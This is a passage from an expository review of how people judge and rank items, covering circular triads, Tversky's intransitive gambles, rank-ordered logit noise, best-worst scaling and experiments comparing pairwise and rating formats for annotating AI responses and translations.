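The number of implied comparisons also grows quickly, to 36 for nine responses, but nobody has to make all of them. A person who sorts efficiently can order four items with at most five comparisons and nine items with at most 19, and infer the rest. However, one mistake can then put more than one pair in the wrong order. Suppose an annotator has correctly put three of the bread responses in the order B, C, A and now has to place D, which belongs last. The annotator compares D with C, wrongly prefers D, and then puts it between B and C. D is now wrongly ranked above both C and A, although the annotator never compared D with A.

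An annotator's criteria may also shift partway through a task. Someone might order the first two responses by accuracy, then notice the practical advice in B and place the rest by usefulness. A longer task gives annotators more time to change criteria and to get tired.

| Mechanism | Nearest direct test in the laboratory | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | People can repeat about seven digits | Ranking texts that stay on the screen strains memory in a similar way |
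| More items at once | People name tones less accurately in larger sets | Ordering items suffers as naming them does |
| Shifting criteria | People choose between gambles by different rules for different pairs | Longer lists cause more shifting |
| Fatigue | None in these experiments | A ranking tires people more than the same information collected in pairs |

All four are plausible, but no test in the table compares a person's ranking of a set with the same person's separate comparisons.

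### Circular triads

Separate comparisons, unlike a ranking, can contain cycles, which reveal some mistakes. A circular triad is a cycle of three items, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith turned the number of such triads into a coefficient of consistency. University of Tübingen's *Number of circular triads and coefficient of consistency* gives it as

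coefficient = 1 − T / T_max

where T is the number of circular triads and T_max is the largest number possible. For n items, T_max is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. A coefficient of 1 means that the answers contain no circular triad.

For four responses, T_max is 4 × 12/24, or 2. Suppose that an annotator's six answers follow the order B, C, A, D except that D beats B. The answers contain two circular triads: B beats C, C beats D and D beats B; and B beats A, A beats D and D beats B. This single reversed answer lowers the coefficient to 1 − 2/2, or 0. If the reversed answer is instead D over C, there is one circular triad and the coefficient is 0.5. If it is D over A, there are no circular triads and the coefficient is 1, because the answers fit the order B, C, D, A. A single slip between neighbours therefore doesn't lower the coefficient, although slips are most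 likely on those pairs.

Kendall and Babington Smith's example was a dog choosing between six foods. Its 15 choices contained five circular triads out of a possible eight, for a coefficient of 0.375. Tossing a coin for each choice would also produce five on average, but the dog did not seem to be choosing at random. It chose meat over every other food except apple, which it chose only over meat. The choice of apple over meat accounts for four of the five triads, and reversing it would raise the coefficient to 0.875.

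Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, noted that Kendall and Babington Smith had justified counting triads only by its simplicity and convenience. Slater instead counted the smallest number of answers that would have to change to produce a consistent order, which is two for the dog. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), show how much the two measures can differ with two sets of choices among 102 items. Reversing a single choice would make either set consistent, but one set contains 1 circular triad and the other contains 100.

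Circular triads are also more common when items are close. *Intransivity on paired-comparisons instruments* reports that earlier researchers had suggested this link, and the Bradley–Terry formula implies it. If an annotator follows the formula exactly and compares three responses with a gap of 0.2 between neighbours, the three answers will be circular about 24% of the time, close to the 25% expected from coin tosses. With gaps of 2, the figure is 3%. Noise alone produces these triads, so an experimenter has to ask the same questions many times to show that someone's preferences are really circular.

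### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce circular preferences that noise could not explain. He started with a rule that seems sensible. An employer who cares most about intelligence, but knows that test scores are unreliable, might choose the more experienced candidate when the difference in intelligence is small. An annotator could likewise put accuracy first but decide on clarity when accuracy scores differ by one point or less. Suppose that X scores 2 for accuracy and 6 for clarity, Y scores 3 and 4, and Z scores 4 and 2. X beats Y and Y beats Z on clarity, but Z beats X on accuracy.

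The experiment used five gambles. Each card showed the prize as a number and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc, so that small differences in probability were hard to see.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning. Eighteen Harvard students took part in a preliminary session, and the eight who showed signs of this pattern returned once a week for five weeks. They chose from each pair 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering their earlier answers.

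The first participant preferred a to b in 15 of 20 choices, b to c in 17, c to d in 16 and d to e in 17, but preferred a to e in only 3. The majority preferences of six of the eight participants contained a circle, and Tversky judged the violation of transitivity statistically significant for five of them. One participant described switching from prize to probability when the difference in probability became large, but doubted that this could lead to a circle. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

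Of 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with these gambles. Only six met it when Tversky doubled the differences in probability, and eight when he made the differences in prize smaller. Circular preferences of this kind therefore depend on some differences being small enough to ignore, as they also are for annotators who compare close responses.

### Preferences that vary but stay in order

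Tversky tested whether a person's majority choices were transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test, and give the example of a student who lets an adviser choose where to meet. The adviser teaches in three different buildings and picks the place nearest to that day's classroom, so each day the three places have a clear order. Over many meetings, the adviser picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. These majority choices form a circle and make the adviser seem irrational, but only because the student has combined days with different orders.

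If a person always has some order in mind, though not always the same one, the choice probabilities must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

for any three items. The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. Tversky's first participant chose a over d 45% of the time, d over e 85% and a over e 15%, which gives 1.15. That is over the limit, but with only 20 choices per pair the excess could easily be luck. The third participant chose a over d 60% of the time, d over e every time and a over e 25%, which gives 1.35.

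Testing all such conditions together, Regenwetter and colleagues found a statistically significant violation for only one of Tversky's eight participants, the third. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two new sets of gambles. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, 23 fitted the transitive model perfectly and only two violated it significantly, both from the same student. The test was reasonably sensitive, detecting 77% of simulated violations. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the same model to patients with brain damage and found that their choices varied but were consistent with transitive preferences.

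Researchers still disagree about whether people have circular preferences. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, questioned the assumption that people draw a fresh order at random for every choice. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications. A model that predicts circular preferences fitted best for two-thirds of the participants for whom they could make predictions. They also report that earlier Bayesian analyses of these data had found strong evidence against the transitive model for about a quarter of participants. The evidence suggests that some people do have circular preferences over gambles designed to produce them, but that most people's inconsistencies can be explained without them.

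The transitive model is also easy to satisfy when preferences are weak, so passing the test does not show that a person has any real preference between close items. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice has probabilities of one half, which give 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, well within the limit. In the 2011 replication, the choices consistent with the model contained from 0 to 55 circular triads per person and set of gambles, and coin tosses would have produced about 50.

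The Bradley–Terry model assumes much more than transitivity. If the adviser picks the alumni center over the library two-thirds of the time, and the library over the coffee shop equally often, the model predicts that the alumni center beats the coffee shop 80% of the time. The actual figure is 33%. A developer who fitted Bradley–Terry to these choices would give all three places the same score, because each wins half its comparisons, and would conclude that the adviser doesn't care where they meet. If the adviser had ranked all three places each day, the student would have seen three definite orders, which are lost when criteria vary between occasions and each pair is compared separately.

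### From tones and gambles to long texts

Unlike simple tones, responses vary in many qualities at once. Miller describes an experiment with tones that varied in six ways, including pitch, loudness and location. Listeners could convey 7.2 bits about them, equivalent to telling about 150 tones apart, but they judged each quality less precisely as more were added. Having many qualities presumably also lets people tell hundreds of responses apart. Ranking responses is difficult because people must weigh one quality against another, so choices between gambles are a closer parallel than judgements of tones.

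Tversky's participants could read the prizes exactly but had to estimate the probabilities by eye, which made the prizes easier to compare. Similarly, an annotator can quickly see which of two responses is longer or better laid out, while checking a factual claim takes work. Annotators may therefore choose between similar responses using the features that are easiest to compare, though the experiments with gambles do not establish this for text.

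Laboratory participants also judged each pair 20 times, which let the experimenters distinguish changeable preferences from circular ones. Annotators may see each pair only once. If their answers conflict, a developer cannot tell from the answers alone whether they were guessing, changing their criteria or following a rule like Tversky's.

Reading time is probably the largest difference. A tone lasts a moment, so almost all the effort goes into the judgement. A 300-word response takes 75 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. An annotator who reads four such responses once each and ranks them spends five minutes reading. Judging all six pairs separately, and reading both responses each time, takes 12 readings and 15 minutes. The memory problem also changes, because a text stays on the screen and the annotator can reread it.

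If annotators spent all their time reading, ranking four responses would take as long as comparing two fresh pairs, and the ranking could be up to about 38% noisier and still give a developer more information. Rereading reduces this advantage, and annotators have most reason to reread when the responses are close in quality. The experiments with tones, weights and gambles provide no estimate of the extra noise or the amount of rereading.

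## Survey and consumer studies of full rankings

For decades, market researchers, economists and political scientists have asked people to rank whole lists. The items are mostly short labels, such as the names of foods or products, that are quick to read, so the results mainly concern the work of ordering them. When the items are long texts, that work is hard to separate from reading time.

### Time and errors as lists grow

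In *A respondent friendly method of ranking long lists*, Heyman and Sailors (2016) asked 98 students to put 30 words in alphabetical order, and only 32% did so correctly. Alphabetical order is fixed, so the mistakes came from sorting and not from uncertain preferences. The result is still compatible with quite accurate sorting, because one misplaced word makes the whole list wrong. If students got each pair of neighbouring words right 96% of the time, and their slips were independent, only about 31% would get all 29 pairs right.

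In a larger experiment, 301 students alphabetised lists of 15 to 40 words by dragging them into place. Heyman and Sailors averaged the positions the students gave each word. In the averaged order, about 97% of pairs were correct for 15 words and 99% for 40, so individual errors mostly cancelled out. A developer who has only one annotator rank each set of responses cannot average out errors within a set.

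The students took about three times as long to rank 40 words (233 seconds) as to rank 15 (74 seconds). This is a smaller increase than Heyman and Sailors' reasoning implies. They argue that the effort of ranking grows with the square of the list's length, because someone who picks items one at a time has to look through everything that remains. By that rule, 40 words should take nearly seven times as long as 15.

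Sauro, Atkins and colleagues, in *How Hard Is It to Rank Items in Surveys?*, also found that ranking time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list. Using survey software from the research firm MeasuringU, they had 541 people each rank two lists of between 4 and 30 items. The first list took about 7 seconds plus 5 seconds per item, or 27 seconds for four items and 52 for nine. People were faster on their second list, but because the study did not measure errors, we can't tell whether they had learned how the interface worked or had stopped thinking as carefully.

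Participants also rated how easy each ranking was. Longer lists felt harder, but length explained only about half of the variation between the average ratings for the first lists. People found it about as hard to rank 10 to 15 activities on a phone company's or home improvement store's website as to rank two or three times as many animals. Sauro and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot set a maximum length by the number of items alone, and must also consider how familiar the items are and how close they are in meaning. Four similar responses from an AI system may well be harder to rank than ten animals.

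### The test for noisier lower ranks

Economists usually assume that an item's score is a weighted sum of its features. A phone's score might rise by 0.2 for each hour of battery life and fall with its price. They estimate these weights, called coefficients, from rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which they call rank-ordered logit. If the model is right, first choices alone should give the same coefficients as complete rankings, apart from random error. Adding the lower ranks should only make the estimates more precise.

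The standard test has three steps.

1. Fit the model to each person's first choice and ignore the rest of the ranking.
2. Add the second choice, treated as a choice among the items that remain, and fit the model again. Then add the third, and so on down the list.
3. Check whether separate coefficients for each rank fit the data significantly better than one set for all ranks.

If people choose less carefully further down the list, the coefficients shrink, because the model measures scores relative to the noise in people's choices. Suppose the coefficient for an hour of battery life is 0.2 in first choices but only 0.1 in later ones. Ten extra hours then raise a phone's score by 2 at the top of the list and by 1 lower down. Between two otherwise equal phones, people would pick the longer-lasting one 88% of the time at the top and 73% lower down.

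Coefficients often do shrink. Chapman and Staelin (1982), in *Exploiting rank ordered choice set data within the stochastic utility model*, found that their estimates changed significantly with the number of ranks they used. They argued that more ranks reduce sampling error but add noisier choices, and suggested adding ranks only while the coefficients stay statistically equal.

Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, analysed rankings of eight mobile phones and found that the coefficients fell as they added ranks. They concluded that people rank their favourites more carefully than the other options. They also proposed a model that multiplies all the scores by a separate scale factor at each rank. The factor is 1 for the first choice, and a factor of 0.5 at a later rank means the noise is twice as large as for the first choice.

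Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi (1992), in *Analysis of the reliability of preference ranking data*, found that the coefficients on features shrank at lower ranks, but the constants that represent a general liking for a particular option sometimes grew. Extra noise alone would shrink both the coefficients and the constants. Ben-Akiva and colleagues suggested thinking of a ranking as a series of separate decisions, in which people might apply different criteria at different ranks.

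More recently, 202 people ranked seven fruit products, six of them made from pomegranates, knowing that they might have to buy one. A model fitted to first choices alone predicted choices best, and adding just the second choices changed its coefficients significantly. Results like these have persuaded many researchers that lower ranks are unreliable because ranking is hard work.

### How the wrong noise produces the same pattern

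Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, showed that the coefficients can shrink even if nobody tires or loses concentration. The test assumes Gumbel noise, which, unlike other kinds of noise, makes the order of the remaining items independent of the first choice.

Their example has three items, called J, K and L here, with scores of 2.2, 1.1 and 0. Each simulated person forms one noisy impression of each item and sorts the three impressions without error. The noise is uniform, so all errors within a fixed range are equally likely. On average, out of every 96 people, 64 put J first, 25 put K first and 7 put L first.

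These first choices imply that J should beat L in 64 of every 71 comparisons (90%). But among the 25 people who put K first, only 20 (80%) rank J above L. People who put K first have usually underrated J, which also makes them more likely to rank L above J.

| Item ranked first | Next comparison | Predicted from first choices | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | K over L | 78% | 69% |
| K | J over L | 90% | 80% |
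| L | J over K | 72% | 71% |

Each second choice is split more evenly than the first choices predict, so the model treats it as noisier. Fitting complete rankings instead of first choices alone lowers the score for J from 2.2 to 1.8 and the score for K from 1.3 to 0.9. With Thurstone's normal noise, J falls from 2.3 to 2.0 and K from 1.3 to just under 1. Normal and Gumbel noise give almost the same probabilities for single pairs, but the difference matters when a model treats a ranking as a series of choices.

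Yan and Yoo then simulated 10,000 datasets for each of several kinds of noise. The standard test should wrongly detect a change in the coefficients in 5% of datasets, and it did with Gumbel noise. With normal noise, three items and 500 people per dataset, it wrongly detected a change in 78%. With five items, the average scale factors were 0.82 for the second choice, 0.71 for the third and 0.63 for the fourth. A researcher would have concluded that the noise had grown by more than half by the last choice, although it was constant.

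Wrong assumptions about noise can also explain the pattern that Ben-Akiva and colleagues found. With K as the reference point in the uniform example, adding the second choices slightly raises the estimated advantage of J over K but reduces that of K over L by almost a third. The effect also grew when Yan and Yoo made the scores smaller relative to the noise, at least over the range they tried. This suggests the test could be especially misleading for subtle preferences.

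*On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*, by Nair, Bhat and colleagues, looks for this problem in two datasets of real rankings. It refits both with rank-ordered probit, which assumes normal noise, and compares the scale factors with those from the usual model.

| Dataset | Decline at lower ranks with Gumbel noise | Decline at lower ranks with normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 91 Dutch students ranking six gaming platforms | Significant at the 10% level for most lower ranks | Smaller, not significant |
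| 903 rankings of four hypothetical buses by bus operators in Hong Kong | Significant | Smaller, still significant |

The normal model also fitted both datasets significantly better. Nair and colleagues conclude that the usual model greatly exaggerates the decline, and that ranked data may be "quite reliable after all". The bus data support the claim of exaggeration better than the claim of reliability, since some decline remained. The gaming data come from only 91 people, and the estimated scale factors still fell with rank, so a real decline could have gone undetected.

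In their simulations, when the true noise was Gumbel, the normal model made coefficients grow with rank, although the simulated people were equally careful at every rank. Switching to the normal model can therefore hide a real decline as well as remove a false one. A hidden decline is less likely here because the normal model fits better, but it is still possible.

### What would separate the two explanations

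Yan and Yoo propose using an estimation method that does not assume a particular noise distribution. If people rank coherently, its coefficients should stay the same as researchers add lower ranks. Yan and Yoo report that Hausman and Ruud tried an early method of this kind and found some evidence that the coefficients were stable, though the method worked only for features that vary continuously, such as price.

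Yan and Yoo (2017) developed a more general method in *Semiparametric Estimation of the Random Utility Model with Rank-Ordered Choice Data*. It uses all the pairs in a ranking and requires only that, in each pair, the item with the higher score is more likely than not to be ranked above the other. The method works under more kinds of noise with complete rankings than with first choices alone, which is a reason to collect complete rankings.

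However, this method fixes the size of one coefficient and estimates the others relative to it. It could show that people weigh price against battery life differently at lower ranks, but not that they had simply become less careful, because extra noise would shrink all the coefficients in the same proportion and leave their ratios unchanged.

A more direct test would be to have people start with their least favourite item and work upwards. If people make more errors as they tire, most of the errors should then be near the top of the ranking. The statistical analysis would need care, because reversing every ranking changes the usual model itself and not just the signs of its coefficients, as Allison and Christakis (1994) explain in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*.

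A researcher could also ask people to compare the same items in pairs. In Yan and Yoo's example, 84 of the 96 rankings place J above L, counting all of them regardless of which item came first. If people form the same impressions when they see only J and L, they will also prefer J in 84 of 96 direct comparisons, whatever the shape of the noise. If ranking makes people less accurate, the share preferring J would be closer to half in the rankings than in the direct comparisons. A developer who splits rankings into pairs for the Bradley–Terry model also counts every pair, so the false decline at lower ranks need not affect the resulting data.

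### People who answer at random

Some people leave a list in the order it appeared, or click along a diagonal in a grid of buttons, without trying to rank the items. Political scientists have recently developed a way to estimate how often this happens, and applied it in a YouGov survey that asked 1,082 American adults to rank their political party, race, gender and religion by importance to their identity.

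The method starts by showing each person the items in a random order, so anyone who ignores the content is equally likely to produce any of the 24 possible rankings. This makes the error predictable, but random answers still make the items look closer in importance than they are.

To estimate the share of random answers, the researchers added an anchor question, a ranking question with a known answer. It asked people to order household, neighbourhood, city or town, and state from smallest to largest, and 754 people, or 69.7%, got it right. Random answers are right one time in 24, so the share of people who answered properly is

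(0.697 − 1/24) / (1 − 1/24) = 0.684

and about 32% answered at random. The researchers assumed that the same share did so in the question about identity. They could then subtract the expected effect of the random answers from the results. Without this correction, party seemed to matter about as much as race. With it, people rarely put party first, and the difference in average rank between party and gender was about one and a half times as large.

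The calculation counts every wrong answer as a sign of random answering, so it overestimates random answering if some people made honest mistakes or read the scale backwards. But the items were shown in random order, which provides separate evidence of the problem. In the identity question, 8.8% of people left the items in the order shown and 6.7% exactly reversed them, when careful answers should produce each pattern 4.2% of the time. Among people who got the anchor question wrong, about 20% either left its items in the order shown or exactly reversed them.

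Random answers on this scale would make a small preference look noticeably weaker. If the true reward gap is 0.5, they would lower the share of annotators who choose the better response from 62% to 58%, and the fitted gap would be only about 0.33.

This evidence does not show that rankings attract more random answers than pairwise comparisons. In other surveys, 34% to 41% of people failed attention checks. In conjoint experiments, which typically ask people to choose between two described options, 19% to 27% gave a different answer when they saw the same question again. Motivation probably matters too. In real elections with ranked ballots, an estimated 0.6% to 3% of voters simply rank candidates in the order listed. Developers could add anchor questions to both pairwise and ranking tasks to find out whether one format gets a higher share of random answers from their own annotators.

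### Best-worst scaling and other compromises

Best-worst scaling, also called maximum difference scaling or max-diff, asks people to pick the best and the worst item from a small set. If an annotator calls B the best and D the worst of the four bread responses, those two choices settle five of the six pairs, and the annotator doesn't have to decide between A and C. With longer lists, this method saves the annotator more work than a full ranking would take, but it also leaves more pairs unsettled. With nine responses, the best and the worst settle only 15 of the 36 pairs.

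Survey designers often spread a long list over several such sets, or over a selection of pairs, and infer the comparisons they did not ask for. Madansky, a market researcher, used an example of 100 rankings of five products to show how these inferences can mislead. In the full rankings, 48% of people preferred product 2 to product 5. Madansky then supposed that the same people had compared only five of the ten pairs, and that 2 against 5 was not among them. If someone prefers 2 to 1 and 1 to 5, we can infer that they prefer 2 to 5, but the answers allowed such an inference for only 31 people. Of these, 61% preferred product 2.

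Three best-worst questions with four products each did better. They settled the comparison for 93 people, of whom 50.5% preferred product 2. Both shortcuts put the wrong product ahead, the second only barely. The people in the example never contradict themselves, so the errors come entirely from which comparisons the answers settle. Splitting a ranking into only pairs of neighbouring items causes a similar bias.

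Heyman and Sailors tested a version for long lists, in which people pick the top few and bottom few items in one go. Another 221 students picked the five words from each list that came first alphabetically and the five that came last. Each extra word in the list added about a quarter of a second to their time, compared with about five seconds for full ranking. With 40 words, however, the order built from their combined choices had a rank correlation (where 1 is a perfect match) of 0.76 with the correct order, compared with 0.98 for full ranking. Because the students mostly agreed about which words belonged at each end, their choices gave little information about the order of the words in between.

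The shortcut did better when people were unsure. Heyman and Sailors had 27 students judge the populations of American states, 25 at a time. The students' combined order correlated 0.76 with the true order when they picked the five largest and five smallest states, and 0.71 when they picked three of each. In their abstract, Heyman and Sailors describe the shortcut as outperforming full ranking in this task, but the differences were not statistically significant.

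In the fruit experiment, the coefficients for best choices differed significantly from those for worst choices. This is a problem for analysts of best-worst data, who often assume that whatever makes an item the best would, in reverse, make it the worst. A person's top two choices also predicted choices better than their best and worst. The best and worst choices came from full rankings, so the experiment does not show how people would answer actual best-worst questions.

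Researchers can also let people leave part of the order unspecified. Allison and Christakis extended the ranking model to allow ties. If someone ties A with D, the model adds the probabilities of the two possible orders, so the tie gives no evidence about which is better, but the model still uses the rest of the ranking.

The main advantage of best-worst scaling over ratings is that people cannot call every item important. Heyman and Sailors note that ratings typically vary little between items. But forcing people to choose produces differences even when they have no preference, so greater variation does not show that best-worst scaling is more reliable. A test of reliability would have the same people judge the same items twice in each format and compare how consistent their answers are.

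Researchers avoid full rankings for practical reasons as well as doubts about reliability. According to an article in the trade magazine Quirk's, awkward and hard-to-find software is one of the main reasons market researchers seldom collect and analyse them. Nair and colleagues likewise suggest that the normal-noise model was rare because, until recently, it took much more computation than the Gumbel model.

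## Experiments comparing question formats

Several experiments have used more than one question format to collect judgements of captions, translations, paintings and chatbot responses, which usually take longer to study than the short labels in most surveys. Most test pairwise comparisons against ratings. They typically measure how long people take and how often they agree, and a few also record which format people find easier. Agreement is only a rough guide to accuracy, because annotators can share a bias, such as a liking for long responses.

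### Pairs against ratings

In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight people judge how well captions matched images. Each person answered ten questions in each of three formats.

| Format | Seconds per question | Agreement between participants | Average gap in quality, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one caption | 10.2 | 85% | 1.4 |
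| Comparing captions of two different images | 9.5 | 95% | 2.6 |
| Comparing two captions of the same image | 9.5 | 90% | 1.2 |

Comparing captions was not significantly faster than rating them, and half the participants took longer to compare two captions of the same image than to rate one. Minni and colleagues suggest that reading time hid the benefit, since a comparison requires reading two captions. Participants still described comparing as more natural and less ambiguous.

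To measure agreement on ratings, Minni and colleagues turned each person's ratings into pairs and dropped the ties. This somewhat raises the measured agreement, because it removes the pairs of captions that people found hardest to separate. Agreement on captions of different images was 95%, partly because those captions differed much more in quality than the rated ones and so were easier to compare. Comparing captions of the same image is a fairer test, and agreement there was only five percentage points higher than for ratings.

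The same research group found a much larger time difference with paintings. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 25 seconds to rate an abstract painting and 14 to compare two. For representational paintings, they took 29 seconds to rate one and 8 to compare two. But participants agreed on only 60% of their direct comparisons of abstract paintings, and on about 68% of the comparisons implied by their ratings. The agreement figures come from five people who each compared five abstract pairs, so the figures could easily change in a larger study.

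*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence for pairs. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts and 50 paintings in each of three categories. They first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 of the category's 1,225 possible pairs on each quality.

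Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's answers into a ranking. Agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.80 for pairs and 0.70 for ratings, where 1 means identical. On average, an expert's placement of a painting differed from the group's consensus by 5.4 positions out of 50 with pairs and 6.6 with ratings. The advantage of pairs tended to be larger for vaguer qualities, such as artistic conception.

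The rankings from pairs also used far more information, since each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons for each expert and quality but received only one rating. However, the experts still agreed more often in pairwise comparisons when Zhao and colleagues looked at single judgements. All five experts gave the same answer on 42% of the pairs they compared directly, and on 29% of the same pairs when the answers were inferred from their ratings. Familiarity could explain some of this difference, because the experts had already seen every painting when they began comparing.

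The experts spent about 108 hours on the comparisons and seven on the ratings. In 108 hours, roughly 15 times as many experts could have rated the paintings, and averaging their ratings would have removed much of the noise. The experiment does not show whether those ratings would have produced a better ranking than the comparisons did.

Crowd workers also did better comparing pairs than giving scores in seven tasks from *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014). For each task, 100 people received either the scoring or the comparison version at random. Shah and colleagues then converted the scores into pairwise comparisons and counted the errors in both versions. The tagline and search tasks had no correct answers, so errors in those tasks are disagreements between people.

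| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
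| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate in every task, but the times are for whole tasks. The comparison version grouped the questions into pairs, so workers apparently gave only half as many answers. If so, they spent about 50 seconds comparing two taglines and 34 seconds scoring one. The tagline task was the only one about the quality of writing, and it had the smallest difference in errors.

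Shah and colleagues do not recommend comparisons in every case, because a comparison conveys less information than a score. They suggest trying both formats on a few items with known answers and choosing comparisons if the error rate for comparisons is low enough.

Wolfert, Kucherenko and colleagues (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, tested 100 people on videos of an avatar with computer-generated gestures. Each person judged ten pairs of videos twice, once by picking the more human-like video and once by rating both from 1 to 5. Comparing took 25 seconds per pair and rating took 31, although only the comparison page let people play both videos at once. The average judgement of a group of 12 people had a reliability of 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings, where 1 is perfect. Only 56% of participants preferred comparing, which is not significantly different from half.

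### Smaller advantages with translations

Pairwise comparisons have done less well in studies of translation, which is closer to what most RLHF annotators judge than gestures or paintings are. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, collected judgements of 800 German-to-English translations. Fourteen university students compared the translations in pairs, and 16 rated them on a five-point scale. The agreement scores below are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

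| Measure | Pairs | Ratings | Standardised ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Annotators' agreement with their own earlier answers | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ease of the task, from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy) | 5.7 | 4.8 | – |

Kreutzer and colleagues standardised the ratings by subtracting each annotator's average and dividing by the spread of that annotator's scores. This removes differences between strict and lenient annotators, and there is no equivalent correction for pairs. Agreement between annotators was highest for standardised ratings, but only their advantage over raw ratings was statistically significant. Self-agreement also did not differ significantly between pairs and ratings.

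Annotators found pairs slightly easier to judge overall, but had trouble when two translations were similar or equally bad. Kreutzer and colleagues had selected translations of similar length but different quality, so the experiment probably contained fewer subtle preferences than a random sample would.

Selecting consistent annotators affected agreement more than the choice of format did. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the eight most self-consistent annotators in the rating task, agreement on standardised ratings rose from 0.28 to 0.51. Keeping the five most self-consistent in the pairwise task raised agreement from 0.24 to 0.39. The researchers chose these cutoffs after seeing the data, so the gain might be smaller in a new group of annotators selected the same way.

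In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) focused on close translations by pairing systems of similar quality. For each passage, the same three professional translators worked in all three formats. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, and picked the better of two without marking errors. The table again shows Krippendorff's alpha.

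| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Picking the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Marking errors in two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Asking annotators only to pick the better translation, the closest of the three formats to ordinary RLHF annotation, barely improved agreement. It cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations, but Song and colleagues judged that it captured subtle differences less well. They suspect that annotators who aren't asked to mark errors have to weigh accuracy, style and other qualities in their heads, and do so differently from one another.

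Seeing two translations together made the translators more consistent about which words they marked as errors. When two German translations contained the same error, translators marked the same words 45% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 79% of the time if they saw them side by side. This suggests that much of the benefit of comparison comes from seeing the alternatives while looking for errors. A ranking interface that shows all the responses together could offer the same benefit.

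### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether rating AI responses and comparing them directly give the same answers. They used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Thirteen crowd workers rated the responses from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared them directly, with four workers judging each item. Both formats allowed ties, which in the rating format meant that two responses received the same rating.

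| Result from the ratings and the direct comparison | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both favour the same response | 27% |
| Both give a tie | 13% |
| The ratings tie, but the comparison favours one response | 28% |
| The comparison gives a tie, but the ratings favour one response | 18% |
| They favour opposite responses | 14% |

Bansal and colleagues emphasise that the formats disagree in about 60% of cases. Most of these cases involve a tie in one format, and only 14% are reversals. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same response about two times in three. But the formats agreed in 41% of cases overall, which is not much better than the 33% expected if the two sets of answers had the same mix of wins and ties but were otherwise unrelated.

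Some of this disagreement may come from differences between people rather than from the format, because different people used each format. Even within the comparison group, a worker's answer matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, counting half a match when only one of the two was a tie. The same workers would have to use both formats to separate these causes.

The two formats contradicted each other more often when the responses had similar ratings. The average difference in ratings was 1.6 points when both formats favoured the same response and 1.3 points when they favoured opposite ones. Workers who compared responses directly were also more evenly split on pairs where the formats disagreed. Noise would produce this pattern even if everyone used the same criteria throughout.

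Bansal and colleagues believe that people also apply different criteria in each format. In their summary, annotators rated denser responses higher but preferred accuracy in direct comparisons. In one of their examples, however, raters penalised the denser response, while people comparing the responses preferred it. The annotators' explanations therefore support the idea that criteria vary, but they do not show a consistent difference between the formats.

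*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed six crowd experiments and found that differences between direct comparisons and scores converted to comparisons were more statistically significant in the more subjective tasks, such as judging taglines and search results. Significance also depends on the number of answers in each task. If the pattern is real, changing the question format for subtle judgements of quality could change which response wins as well as how noisy the answers are.

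### Too many pairs, and how sorting helps

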